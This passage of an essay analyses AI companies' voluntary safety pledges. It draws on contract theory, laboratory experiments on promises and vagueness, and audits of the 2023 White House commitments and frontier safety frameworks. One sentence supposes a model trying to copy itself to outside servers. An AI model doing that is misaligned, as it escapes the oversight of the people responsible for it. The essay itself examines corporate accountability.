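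Precise terms can also draw effort away from whatever they leave out. Rasmusen describes a salesman whose employer can measure his sales but not the time he spends helping colleagues. If his pay depends on sales, he'll stop helping, and the employer may do better to drop the sales bonus. A developer that has promised to reach a certain score on a published safety test may similarly neglect dangers that the test doesn't cover.

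Scott and Triantis think a mix of precise and vague terms in one document often works best, with the precise ones limiting what a court may consider. An AI company could promise to withhold any model that fails one of several listed tests, and also any model that an outside panel considers about as dangerous. The list would set a minimum that the company couldn't argue away. The general clause would cover dangers nobody had thought to list, and would make it harder for the company to satisfy the wording while defeating its purpose, as Fisher Body did with its General Motors contract.

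### What a precise request gives away

Someone who asks for a detailed clause may reveal why he wants it. Rasmusen gives the example of a professional athlete who asks his team for extra health insurance. The team may conclude that he isn't feeling well and offer him a lower salary. Knowing this, he might not ask, and the contract would have a gap that both sides could have filled at little cost. *Incomplete Contracts and Signalling* (Spier, 1992) proves the general result that, when it costs something to draft or enforce a clause, contracts are less complete if one party has private information than if both know everything.

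An AI company may choose vague wording to avoid suspicion. If it were the only company to announce what it would do if one of its models tried to copy itself to outside servers, journalists might reasonably ask whether one already had. A promise to "manage emerging risks" would attract less attention. The company's motive may be innocent, but the vaguer pledge is worse for the public.

If a regulator or industry body asked every developer for the same clause, no company would reveal anything by including it, just as an athlete reveals nothing about his health if every player's contract provides the same insurance. A company could still reveal something by refusing the clause.

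Rasmusen's own explanation for gaps is that contracts take effort to read. A builder can copy pages of clauses from a book, but his customer has to work out what they mean and whether any will hurt her. She may reject a complicated clause that would have helped them both because checking it isn't worth the trouble. The public has even less time to study a long safety policy than a customer has to study a building contract. This is a good reason to keep pledges short, but a short pledge can still name an amount and a date.

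### What companies actually write

Sanga tested Bernheim and Whinston's argument on real contracts. California's courts won't enforce an employee's promise not to join a competitor after leaving a job, while most other American states enforce such promises if their terms are reasonable. A California employer can't sue executives who break this promise, so the theory predicts that one that wants it kept will hold something back to reward those who keep it.

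Sanga collected 422 executive contracts that large technology companies disclosed between 1996 and 2015. A promise not to compete appeared in 26 per cent of the California contracts and 85 per cent of the others. California contracts with both that promise and severance pay nearly always spread the payments over at least as long as the promise lasted. In 2007, for example, Symantec agreed to pay a departing employee $191,253.76, half at once and half after nine months, during which the employee was not to work for Microsoft, Oracle, IBM or several other rivals.

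The California contracts also made severance depend on the employee's promise not to join a rival. That promise was legally void, which probably made the severance unenforceable too. If so, the employee could join a rival, the company could stop paying severance, and neither could sue. Sanga found this arrangement in 98 per cent of the California contracts that had both terms, and in none of those from elsewhere. The version published in 2018 reports the same pattern.

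These results support the theory, though judging by the percentages, only about 40 California contracts had both terms. The claim that the severance was unenforceable depends on Sanga's reading of how a court would rule. The contracts also can't show whether the executives stayed away from competitors, but they do show that rich companies with good lawyers sometimes give up a legal right on purpose.

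Sanga's model also suggests when such arrangements last. A firm hires employees one after another, and each can see how it treated the last. The contract guarantees wages but leaves severance to the firm. If the firm withholds severance, it gains 1 now but loses 1 in every later period, because nobody will trust it again. It therefore pays severance if it values a payoff in the next period at more than half of the same payoff today. Without a contract, the firm could also refuse to pay wages, which would raise its immediate gain to 2. It would then pay what it promised only if it valued the next period's payoff at more than two thirds of the same payoff today. Guaranteeing wages thus makes the vague promise of severance easier to keep, because it limits how much the firm can gain by cheating.

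An AI pledge that is vague throughout contains no such guarantee. A company that expects to stop needing anyone's trust is like a firm that puts little value on the future.

Relying on incomplete agreements can go wrong, as it did at large American law firms in 2009. According to Hwang, these firms hired students for the summer without detailed contracts, and everyone understood that almost all of the students would later get permanent jobs. After the financial crisis hit, Kirkland & Ellis made no offer to a significant proportion of its summer recruits, and Skadden postponed its recruits' start date indefinitely. The students could criticize the firms to other students, but that didn't get them jobs. The understanding had worked for years, but several firms abandoned it when it became expensive to honour.

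Other research finds benefits in vague promises. In *Effects of Contract Ambiguity in Interorganizational Governance*, Zheng, Griffith and colleagues (2020) examined ambiguity in what franchisors promise to do, which is closer to an AI company's vagueness about its own duties. They conclude that such ambiguity can improve performance by encouraging franchisors and franchisees to solve problems together and by deterring litigation. But franchisees work with their franchisor regularly and can raise problems directly. Most people have no such relationship with an AI company, and they gain little from a promise that discourages lawsuits.

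Epstein (2014), in *Facilitating Incomplete Contracts*, cites research suggesting that very detailed contracts can stifle people's own motivation and that looser ones can bring out more effort, including in contracts between governments and private firms. This could well be true of safety research, where a good scientist goes beyond any checklist. It is much less convincing for promises to share profits or hand over control, because keeping them takes little creative effort but means giving up something valuable.

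Hwang doubts that somebody always chose the vague wording for a reason, as all these explanations assume. She interviewed two dozen people, mostly lawyers, who negotiate deals from inside large companies. They described working at length to get agreement within their own companies before they met the other side. One said that leaders of about a dozen functions "all have to be nodding together" before a proposed deal reached the chief executive. Hwang argues that some gaps in contracts are by-products of this process.

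The interviews show that companies negotiate internally, but they don't show how many vague clauses result. Several interviewees said that senior executives take more control in mergers, where some of the best-known vague clauses appear. Still, the explanation is plausible for AI pledges. A safety team may want a firm commitment to pause while the sales team wants none, and both can accept "appropriate measures". Governments that sign a joint declaration have the same difficulty on a larger scale. If a pledge was written this way, a chief executive who later explains what the company "really meant" may be describing an intention the company never had.

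### Who holds the discretion

In the ministry example, in mergers and in California, vagueness helps the party that depends on someone else's unverifiable behaviour by giving it discretion. The ministry can reduce its order, the buyer can abandon the purchase and the employer can stop paying severance. With most AI pledges, the company whose behaviour is in doubt has the discretion.

Suppose a government leases land and power to an AI company for a data centre, and may end the lease if the company's safety work becomes "materially worse". The company can't tell how much it could cut before losing the site, so it has reason to be cautious. If the company instead promises to keep its safety work at "an appropriate level", it can cut the budget and call the new level appropriate. This term is about as vague as the first, but it gives the company an excuse rather than giving the government a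 way to respond. A government could also use the lease clause to pressure a company that had done nothing wrong, so both sides would want a court or arbitrator to hear disputes.

A pledge that is vague about its maker's duties can still serve the people it is meant to help. This is most likely when nobody could sensibly have been more specific at the time, when someone independent of the maker will later decide what the words require, and when a fixed minimum limits what the maker can gain by reading them narrowly. If no court can enforce the pledge, the maker must also need the beneficiaries' trust, or fear some other penalty, when the pledge falls due.

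Vagueness serves only the maker of a pledge when the maker interprets its own words and nobody can penalize it, or when it could easily have stated the missing detail. Hwang gives a domestic example. Taylor offers to walk the dog if her roommate Meredith will empty the dishwasher, which beeps when it finishes. Meredith replies that she'll "deal with the dishwasher", so she can keep her word by switching it off instead of emptying it.

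## Experiments on promises, vague wording and self-serving readings

If Meredith promises to "deal with" the dishwasher and then switches it off instead of emptying it, the vague wording lets her tell herself that she kept her word and makes it harder for Taylor to accuse her of breaking it. Economists have studied both effects in laboratories, mostly by paying students a few dollars to play games with strangers. Players can't take each other to court, and many pairs meet only once, so neither fear of a lawsuit nor hope of future business can explain why they keep a promise.

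### Promises that nobody can enforce

Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, put students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, into anonymous pairs. If one student, A, stayed out of a partnership, each of them got $5. If A joined, the other student, B, could either take $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die. A then received $12 unless the die came up 1. Nobody told A what B had done, so an A who ended up with nothing couldn't tell whether B had taken the $14 or rolled a 1.

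Without communication, 44 per cent of Bs chose to roll, compared with 67 per cent when Bs could first send A a written note. In a version that paid each player $7 if A stayed out, the share rose from 25 to 49 per cent when Bs could send notes. Notes from A to B had no significant effect.

Charness and Dufwenberg counted any statement of intent as a promise. Of the 48 Bs who made one, 38 chose to roll, compared with 14 of the 43 who wrote something else or nothing. Part of this gap is probably due to self-selection, because a B who planned to take the $14 may have avoided making a promise. But self-selection doesn't explain why more Bs rolled overall when they could send notes. *Trust and Promises over Time* lists several other experiments in which messages like these increased cooperation.

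Charness and Dufwenberg's explanation is guilt. In their model, B feels guilty about giving A less than B thinks A expects. If B believes that A puts a probability p on B rolling, then A expects 10p dollars on average, and a B who takes the $14 disappoints A by that amount. B gains only $4 by taking the money, so B rolls if

g × 10p > 4,

where g is the guilt B feels per dollar of disappointment. With g at 0.5, B rolls once p is above 0.8, so a promise that raises p from 0.6 to 0.9 changes B's decision. The data fit this account, since Bs who rolled thought that As expected more of them than other Bs did.

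By contrast, Vanberg (2008), in *Why do people keep their promises?*, found that changes in expectations couldn't account for the effect of promises, and concluded that people prefer to keep their word for its own sake. In the experiment reported in *Promises as commitments*, half of the messages never reached the other player. People who had written a promise were more trustworthy than others even when nobody received it. That fits Vanberg's view, although trustworthy people may also be more likely to write promises.

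The disagreement matters for vague pledges. A loosely worded pledge that raises high hopes could still influence a conscientious chief executive if she feels guilty about disappointing others. But if she mainly cares about keeping her word, she can satisfy her conscience by reading the pledge narrowly.

Charness and Dufwenberg (2010), in *Bare promises*, tested pre-written promises and found only limited support for the idea that people keep promises because they dislike making false statements or want to avoid guilt. People may feel more bound by words they chose themselves. If so, a chief executive may feel less bound by a pledge that her communications team drafted and she signed than by one she wrote herself.

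Fear of what the experimenters might think doesn't seem to explain the original result. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports a replication that used a double-blind procedure meant to rule out the influence of an outside observer, and its data were statistically indistinguishable from the original data. So at least some students keep a promise even when nobody would know they had broken it.

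### Excuses people make to themselves

People become much less generous when they have an excuse. Kuang, Dana and Weber, in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, had players choose between two ways to split money with a stranger, either $5 each or $6 for themselves and $1 for the stranger, and 74 per cent chose the equal split. In another version, a coin toss had settled whether the $6 option would hurt or help the stranger, and players could find out which for free by clicking a button. About half didn't click. When the $6 option did hurt the stranger, only 37 per cent of players chose the equal split.

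In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Larson and Capra (2009) tested whether people had just been avoiding an extra click. They repeated the experiment with 54 students at Emory University, who had to open one of two folders whether or not they wanted the information. Fair choices fell from 78 to 22 per cent. Judging by the percentages, each figure comes from only about nine people, but the result is close to the original.

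An AI company that has promised not to release a dangerous model could avoid information in a similar way. It might skip the test most likely to find a danger and then truthfully say that it had found none.

Emily Haisley and Roberto Weber's *Self-serving interpretations of ambiguity in other-regarding behavior* (2010) describes an experiment on something closer to vague wording. Players chose between a roughly equal division and an unfair one, in which the other person's payment also depended on a lottery. Some players knew the lottery had a 50 per cent chance of paying out, while others faced ambiguous odds. People usually dislike unknown odds, but these players chose the unfair option more often when the odds were unknown. They seem to have taken a hopeful view of the other person's chances because it made their own choice look less unfair.

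Haisley and Weber (2005) report in *Favorable Interpretations of Ambiguity and Unstable Preferences for Fairness*, an earlier version of the work, that players kept this favorable view even when they could earn money by being accurate. The view disappeared when the experimenters held players to the attitude toward ambiguity they had shown before they had anything to justify. Muharam notes in a bachelor's thesis that not every later study has found that unknown odds excuse selfishness better than known odds.

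If the result holds for companies, it matters a lot when they define their terms. A developer that decides what counts as a "dangerous" test score after seeing the score may sincerely believe in whatever definition allows it to go ahead. That would be harder if it had published a threshold a year earlier, before it knew which number would suit it. This bias doesn't require bad faith, so hiring honest managers wouldn't be enough to prevent it.

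### Vague statements instead of lies

In *Hiding an Inconvenient Truth*, Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters (2010) studied what people do when the truth is awkward. Their 96 participants, mostly economics and business students at Tilburg University, played 21 rounds in pairs, changing partners each round. Both players could contribute to a joint project whose value was low, medium or high. One player, the leader, moved first and was the only one who knew the value.

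The middling project created the temptation. If both players contributed, each earned 90 points, compared with 40 if neither did. But a follower who let the leader contribute alone earned 100 and left the leader with 30. The leader therefore wanted the follower to believe the project had a high value, because then each player would do better by contributing.

Some leaders had to name a single value for the project. When the project was middling, they misreported its value in more than 70 per cent of cases, and in 43 per cent they contributed and called the value high. Other leaders could also name several values or leave the message blank. They did this in 18 per cent of cases, and about 40 per cent of their messages about middling projects were vague. In both groups, about 28 per cent plainly said "middling", so vague messages seem to have replaced lies rather than honest ones. *Hiding an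 inconvenient truth* (2011), the published version, describes the same shift from lies to vagueness.

A simpler game gave a similar result. In *Lying Aversion and Vague Communication* (Sun and Papadokonstantaki, 2023), 231 students at Washington University in St. Louis each drew a random number from 1 to 10 and were asked to report it. They earned half the reported number in dollars. In one task they had to report a single number. In the other they could report several, and a computer picked one at random to determine the payment.

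In one experiment, a student who drew a 3 would earn $1.50 by reporting it and $5 by claiming a 10. He could also report "3, 8, 9 or 10", which was true in the sense that it included the 3, and was worth $3.75 on average. Among 97 anonymous students whose real draws the software recorded, lying fell from 43 to 31 per cent when vague reports were allowed, but the average number reported rose from 7.6 to 8.1. Of the 16 students who lied when they had to be precise but told the truth when they could be vague, 15 had lied by claiming a 10.

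Requiring precision therefore leads some people to lie when they would otherwise have been vague. But a lie about a number is easier to expose than a misleading range. Both experiments are about reports of facts rather than promises, so they are most relevant to what a company says when its pledge falls due. A developer whose tests found moderate risk might be unwilling to report "low risk" but happy to report "low to moderate risk".

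### What listeners make of it

Sun and Papadokonstantaki also tried to separate the wish to be honest from the wish to look honest. In some sessions, cameras were off and students used screen names that the experimenters couldn't link to real people. In others, cameras were on and the experimenters knew who had sent each report. About half of the anonymous students sent vague reports, compared with 75 per cent of those the experimenters could identify.

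The identifiable students also disguised their vagueness better. Their vague reports contained more numbers than those in the comparable anonymous sessions, and 49 per cent of the reports were unbroken ranges such as "5, 6 or 7", compared with 32 per cent in the anonymous sessions. An unbroken range looks more innocent than "3 or 10". Students apparently used vagueness partly to protect their image, not only to spare their conscience. This is a reason to expect more vagueness from companies, which always make their pledges under their own names.

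Whether vague wording works depends on the audience. In the Tilburg game, a vague message should have made followers suspicious, because leaders with a high-value project usually said so plainly. When a leader contributed and described the value as "middling or high", it was high only 7 per cent of the time. Followers still contributed in 71 per cent of these cases, not much less than the 87 per cent after a plain "high".

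Followers seem to have stopped paying attention to the messages and copied what the leader did, rather than simply being fooled by vagueness. When vague messages were available, they contributed 74 per cent of the time even after a leader who contributed had plainly said "middling", compared with 33 per cent when every message had to be precise. Serra-Garcia and colleagues suggest that followers may have had too little practice with so many possible messages. The public has even less practice with AI pledges, most of which have never come due.

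Listeners in the Santa Barbara experiment were more alert to whether they had received a promise. After receiving one, 79 per cent of A players joined the partnership, compared with 37 per cent of those who received a different message or none. It was easy to tell whether a message contained an explicit promise, but readers of a company's safety policy may have more trouble noticing that a confident paragraph contains no commitment.

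Vague wording can sometimes help people communicate accurately. Sun and Papadokonstantaki cite a 2022 experiment by Wood in which senders passed on more accurate information when they could choose between vague and precise messages. An honest sender who isn't sure of the facts may need to give a range to convey that uncertainty.

None of these experiments compares how harshly people judge broken vague promises and broken precise ones, so they only indirectly support the assumption that vague wording lowers q, the probability that observers judge a company to be in breach. A more direct test would be fairly easy to run with the Santa Barbara game. Some Bs could send "I will roll" and others "I will do what is fair". The experimenters would then tell A what B had done and let A pay a dollar to fine B.

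### What fixed terms cost

The evidence so far mostly favours precise terms, but experiments have also examined their drawbacks. *Contracts as Reference Points* (Fehr, Hart and Zehnder, 2011) was a laboratory test of Hart and Moore's idea that a contract shapes what people feel entitled to. Buyers and sellers traded under either a rigid contract, which fixed the price, or a flexible one, which allowed a range of prices. The flexible contract should have been better for both sides, because they could adjust to events. But many sellers with flexible contracts engaged in "shading", delivering poorer work than they could have. There was much less shading under rigid contracts.

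Erlei and Reinhold, in *To Choose or Not to Choose*, point out that poor work ("shading") raised the seller's own costs, so sellers weren't doing it for money. They were probably resentful about getting less than they felt the contract allowed. A rigid contract gives them less to resent, but the parties can't adapt. Shading also fell when the experimenters narrowed the range of prices in the flexible contracts.

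An AI company that pledges to share its profits could apply this by promising between 5 and 10 per cent instead of "a fair share". Some people would take "a fair share" to mean half and feel cheated by 5 per cent. The range would leave the company some flexibility and give people less reason to feel cheated later.

An important weakness of the comparison is that traders in the original experiment competed over the terms, while a company normally writes its public pledge alone. Fehr, Hart and Zehnder found in *Contracts, Reference Points, and Competition* that contracts no longer shaped people's sense of entitlement when the terms were set without competition, so readers may not accept even a precise figure in a pledge as fair. In *How Do Informal Agreements and Renegotiation Shape Contractual Reference Points?* (2011), Fehr, Hart and Zehnder also acknowledge that the earlier studies left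 out informal agreements, and most public pledges are more like informal agreements than contracts.

Fixed minimum requirements may also discourage effort. In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Falk and Kosfeld (2006) let one player, the principal, impose a minimum on another, the agent, who then chose how much to do for the principal. Most agents did less when the principal imposed a minimum, and most of those who did less said they saw it as a sign of distrust.

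Other researchers have had trouble reproducing this. *Hidden Costs of Control* (Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer, 2010) ran the experiment three more times, with 364 students in total, and the results "largely conflict" with the original ones. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020) call the evidence from different countries mixed and suggest that local institutions might affect how people react to control. Outside the laboratory, *Is There a Hidden Cost of Control in Naturally Occurring Markets?* used data from nearly 3,000 households and found little sign that control backfires. Workers in that study worked hardest when their rewards depended on what they did.

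Even if the effect is real, it gives a developer little reason to keep its own pledge vague, because a company that sets a minimum for itself isn't showing distrust of anyone. A regulator that imposes a minimum might offend a company whose safety team already does more, and the team could lose some enthusiasm. The regulator would have to weigh that against the improvement at companies that do less than the minimum.

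### From students to boards

The participants in Santa Barbara earned $16 on average, and one in role B gained $4 by breaking a promise. A board that has promised to give up control of an advanced AI system could gain billions by keeping control, and experiments on students cannot show how many directors would keep the promise anyway.

The percentages changed substantially even between two versions of the same game. Among Bs who could send notes, raising the payment for staying out from $5 to $7 lowered the share who rolled from 67 to 49 per cent, although B still stood to gain only $4 by being selfish. That 79 per cent of promise-makers in Santa Barbara kept their promises therefore doesn't mean that 79 per cent of companies would. The experiments are better evidence that people look for excuses than of how often a company would use one.

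Boards and ministries also decide in groups. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* argues that people can keep a biased belief much more easily when all their peers share it. Directors who have spent years hearing that their company is the responsible one may find it easy to agree that "safe" means whatever they have already achieved. But a board keeps minutes and takes legal advice, and one dissenting director can force the others to give reasons. The anonymous students in laboratory experiments face none of these checks, so group decisions could be more or less self-serving than theirs.

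Time makes an even bigger difference. The students kept or broke their promises within about an hour, but an AI pledge may fall due ten years after publication, when the chief executive or minister who made it may have left. Vanberg's participants wanted to keep their own word, but a successor may not feel bound by someone else's, especially if the wording lets her say she is keeping it.

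## What the published AI pledges commit their makers to

A successor's leeway would depend on the wording of the pledges. Since 2025, several research teams have read AI companies' pledges line by line and scored them. Most of the scores are low, but the studies measure different things, and one method would make almost any voluntary promise look weak.

### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues looked for evidence that the 16 companies had kept their commitments.

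The July version applied only to models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", which then included systems such as GPT-4. A company could therefore release a model slightly weaker than its rivals' best without the pledge covering it. The September version mostly closed this gap by covering models more powerful than the company's own best.

Neither version explained how to tell whether a company had kept a commitment, so Wang and colleagues had to devise their own test. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, based on the White House's wording, and searched for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 answers and agreed on 76 per cent, compared with the roughly 50 per cent expected from random answers. The team attributed much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording, and some to how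 unevenly companies document what they do. Customers and journalists are unlikely to judge the pledges more consistently than researchers who studied them closely.

The average company scored 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The averages for the eight commitments ranged just as widely:

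| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarking and tracing AI-made audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information with companies and governments | 53% |
| Red-teaming (attacking one's own models to find dangers) | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% |

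The watermarking score overstates the industry's performance because half of the companies don't make models that produce audio or images, so they passed automatically. The other half averaged 84 per cent, which is still higher than the score for any other commitment.

Model weights are the numbers that a system learns in training, and anyone who steals them has the system. The commitment to secure them has the lowest average score of any commitment. Wang and colleagues give two averages for it because they score Palantir at 0 in one place and 100 in another, but it ranks last with either. Some companies may score low because they keep their security measures secret to protect them.

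The vaguest promises are about research on risks to society. Companies commit "generally" to things like "advancing privacy" and "protecting children". Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company's other behaviour contradicted it. Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

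A vague promise can also look broken if the scorer chooses a stricter test. Twelve of the 16 companies passed the test for "advancing AI safety research", but only Google and Inflection passed the one for "empowering trust and safety teams". To pass the second test, Wang and colleagues required a company to identify such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or real authority. The White House text did not require companies to do either.

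Companies reporting on their own compliance interpreted the commitments in ways that made them easier to meet. Salesforce cited its programme that rewards people for finding security flaws, but did not say whether it covered the company's AI systems. Meta counted material it had already made public as "information sharing", though Wang and colleagues interpreted that commitment as requiring companies to share something beyond what they had published.

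A zero in this study means only that the researchers found no public evidence, and seven of the eight commitments didn't require companies to publish any. A pass doesn't show that the pledge changed anything, either. For example, all 16 companies described what their models can do, but any company would do that anyway to sell its product.

### Frontier safety frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to publish frontier safety frameworks, which are policies on how they test their most capable models and what they will do if the models prove dangerous. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks that companies had published. The researchers worked at SaferAI, an organisation that had helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third.

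The assessment used 65 weighted criteria, based on how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. A framework scored 0 per cent on a criterion if it didn't mention it, 50 per cent if it covered it with important gaps, and 100 per cent only if nobody could reasonably ask for more. Overall scores ran from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent.

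These scores are low, but Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark "aspirational" and point out that aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop their practices. They therefore also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best text that any of the 12 had written on each criterion. For example, if one company scored 50 per cent on testing and 0 on audits, and another did the reverse, each would average 25 per cent, but a company that copied the stronger text on each topic would score 50. Across all 65 criteria, a company that did this would score 54 per cent, three times the median score.

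This undermines the excuse that nobody knows how to write a firmer pledge. The excuse is weakest for governance, because banks and power stations have long had risk committees and auditors. The copier would score 75 per cent there, while the median company scores 20. The excuse is more believable for measuring risk and deciding how much to accept, where the copier would score only 39 per cent.

On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best text came from a company outside the five leading developers. Stelling and colleagues suggest that such companies may face less pressure to carry out what they write. It is easier for a company to promise strong safeguards for dangerous models if it doesn't expect to build one.

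### "May consider"

Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about pausing, which is the most expensive thing a developer could promise. A company that says it "may consider" pausing keeps its word whether it pauses, considers pausing but carries on, or never considers it at all.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI scored 50 per cent for a clear policy of stopping when their safeguards fall short, and the other eight companies scored 25 or less. OpenAI had committed to "halt further development" at its highest level of danger, but didn't say whether it would withdraw a model already in use. Meta had committed to stop if its safeguards failed, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" an attack. If a rival's model could help with the same attack, Meta could argue that its promise didn't apply.

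xAI's framework puts a number on the misuse it wants to prevent, "more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damages". That is unusually precise. But xAI promises only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". Precision about the harm does little good if the response is optional.

Most frameworks explain who decides whether to release a model, and ten of the 12 scored at least 50 per cent for this. The people they name usually run the company. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made "the ultimate determination". OpenAI's leaders were responsible for all final decisions, "including accepting residual risks".

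Stelling and colleagues deliberately gave lower marks for discretionary language, so the low percentages partly reflect their view of what a framework is for. The quotations are better evidence, because readers can see without a scoring system that "may" is weaker than "will".

### Promises to decide later

Many frameworks also contain promises to define a threshold, safeguard or procedure later instead of stating it now. Google DeepMind, for instance, promised "iterative and flexible tailoring" of its safeguards to the risks it meets. Anthropic promised to make "an affirmative case" that its future models were safe, without describing how.

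The pledges tend to give the least detail about the most dangerous models. Anthropic ranked its protections by AI Safety Level, with higher levels for more dangerous models. It described its safeguards against misuse in detail at level 2 and only in outline at level 3, and set no threshold for them at level 4. OpenAI explained how it would secure a model with "High" capability, but not one with "Critical" capability. G42 described its safeguards for only the first three of its four levels.

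One innocent explanation for the vagueness of the pledges is that nobody has yet built the most dangerous systems, so engineers don't know what will contain them. The scores offer some support for this, because companies wrote precisely where the engineering was mature. Amazon wrote nearly three pages on information security, including the encryption standards it uses, and scored 74 per cent. The best score for safeguards against misuse, a much younger field, was 40 per cent.

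A company can state how well a safeguard must work before it knows how to build one. For example, it could promise not to release a model if testers can trick the model into giving dangerous help more than once in a hundred attempts. None of the 12 frameworks contained a measurable target like this. A company that sets the target only after building the model risks the self-serving interpretations seen in the experiments.

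### Safety compared with whom?

Under some frameworks, a company's duties depend on what its competitors do. Anthropic's framework allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer had released an equally dangerous model without them, because Anthropic's model would then add little to the total risk. Google DeepMind's third framework, published in September 2025, also lets the company consider how much risk a model adds compared with its competitors' models.

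The reasoning makes sense for a single company, since holding back a model does little for the public if people can get an equivalent one from a competitor. But if every company follows the same rule, one careless developer can lower the standard for all of them without any of them breaking a promise. Stelling and colleagues note that fixed thresholds, by contrast, put careful companies at a disadvantage.

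Under its version of this clause, OpenAI may relax its safeguards only if it has "rigorously" confirmed what the other developer did, finds no meaningful increase in the overall risk of severe harm, announces the change, and stays more protective than that developer. OpenAI itself judges whether it has met most of these conditions, but outsiders could see whether it announced the change.

### Pledges that got weaker

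Two companies rewrote their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them, and both loosened some of their promises. In February 2025, xAI had committed to notify law enforcement "immediately" in an emergency. By August, xAI had changed the wording to "may notify". It also dropped its commitment to have outside experts test its safeguards.

The old version of Google DeepMind's pledge set one of its danger levels at AI that speeds up AI research substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020 to 2024. The new version removes the number and replaces the years with "historical rates". It also replaces the three councils named to review decisions with an "appropriate governance function", a term that could describe almost any person or group.

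Neither company gave clear reasons for these changes. They may have had good ones, and their internal practices may not have changed at all. But an outsider comparing two versions can't tell whether the company learned something that justified the change or became less willing to keep a difficult commitment. Anthropic handled this better in February 2026. When it dropped its commitment to pause regardless of what competitors do, it published a long explanation, so readers could at least dispute its reasons.

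### Who can overrule whom at OpenAI

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) sorted the framework's clauses by how strongly they push people to act, from allowing something to encouraging, requesting or demanding it. A gate that locks itself behind walkers makes a demand because nobody can get round it, whereas a sign asking them to shut the gate only makes a request.

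An analysis using this method found that the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework demanded nothing. The framework requested systematic testing for parts of three of the 24 categories of AI risk in a catalogue compiled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, mainly covering biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself.

Coggins and colleagues find that the framework demands nothing, partly because it is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". The same is true of every pledge that no court enforces, so by that standard even a promise to switch off every data centre on 1 January 2030 would be only a request. The finding is therefore less damning than it sounds, because the method is poor at distinguishing a firm promise from one that is easy to evade.

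They also conclude that the framework encourages OpenAI to release models with a "Medium" ability to cause severe harm. Their evidence is that OpenAI removed the labels "low" and "medium" because, it said, those levels had played no practical part in its work. But on their own scale, a document that doesn't mention something seems to allow it rather than encourage it.

The study is more useful on who can overrule whom. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints the group's members and can reject its advice or make decisions without it. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board may reverse them.

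Coggins and colleagues doubt that OpenAI's board provides much of a check, because they believe that the chief executive, Sam Altman, co-leads the committee. Their only source for this is OpenAI's 2024 announcement of the committee's formation, which can't show who was leading it when they wrote in 2025. Their better reason is that the board tried to hold Altman to account in 2023 and failed, so even strong formal powers may be hard for it to use.

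### What a score leaves out

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses both what companies publish and what they do. The institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+.

The three studies can stand side by side for the companies they share:

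| Company | Framework text (Stelling and colleagues) | 2023 commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Overall grade, 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 80% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | 83% | C |
| Meta | 21% | 67% | D+ |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 20% | 77% | C |
| Microsoft | 18% | 73% | not graded |
| Amazon | 18% | 67% | not graded |
| xAI | 16% | did not sign | F |
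| Nvidia | 16% | 50% | not graded |
| Cohere | 8% | 43% | not graded |

The percentages in the first two columns aren't comparable, because one study measured documents against nuclear power and the other gave a point for any adequate evidence of action. Rankings are safer to compare, and Anthropic and OpenAI lead all three. Meta ranks above Google when scorers look only at the framework, because its text is a little more explicit, but below Google when they also consider what a company does.

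The index also grades safety frameworks separately, from B− for Anthropic to F for DeepSeek and Mistral. The reviewers complained that the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority to decide. These criticisms largely agree with Stelling and colleagues.

The grades may partly reflect the views of the people who gave them. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the panel included several people already very worried about advanced AI. Each reviewer chose how to weight each indicator, and the institute published only averages, so outsiders can't see how much the reviewers disagreed. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that let customers download a model and add their own safety controls.

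A study that scores only texts has other limitations. Stelling and colleagues admit that a company may do more in private than it publishes, or less than it promises. xAI, for instance, committed to share its evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without the usual document reporting them. The scores also don't measure whether a threshold is any good. A company that promised to act once its model had helped ten separate groups build a deadly virus would score well for precision, even though that threshold is far too high.

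The 2025 scores also go out of date as companies revise their policies. Anthropic scored 34 per cent for version 2.2 of its policy, which it replaced with version 3 in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe.

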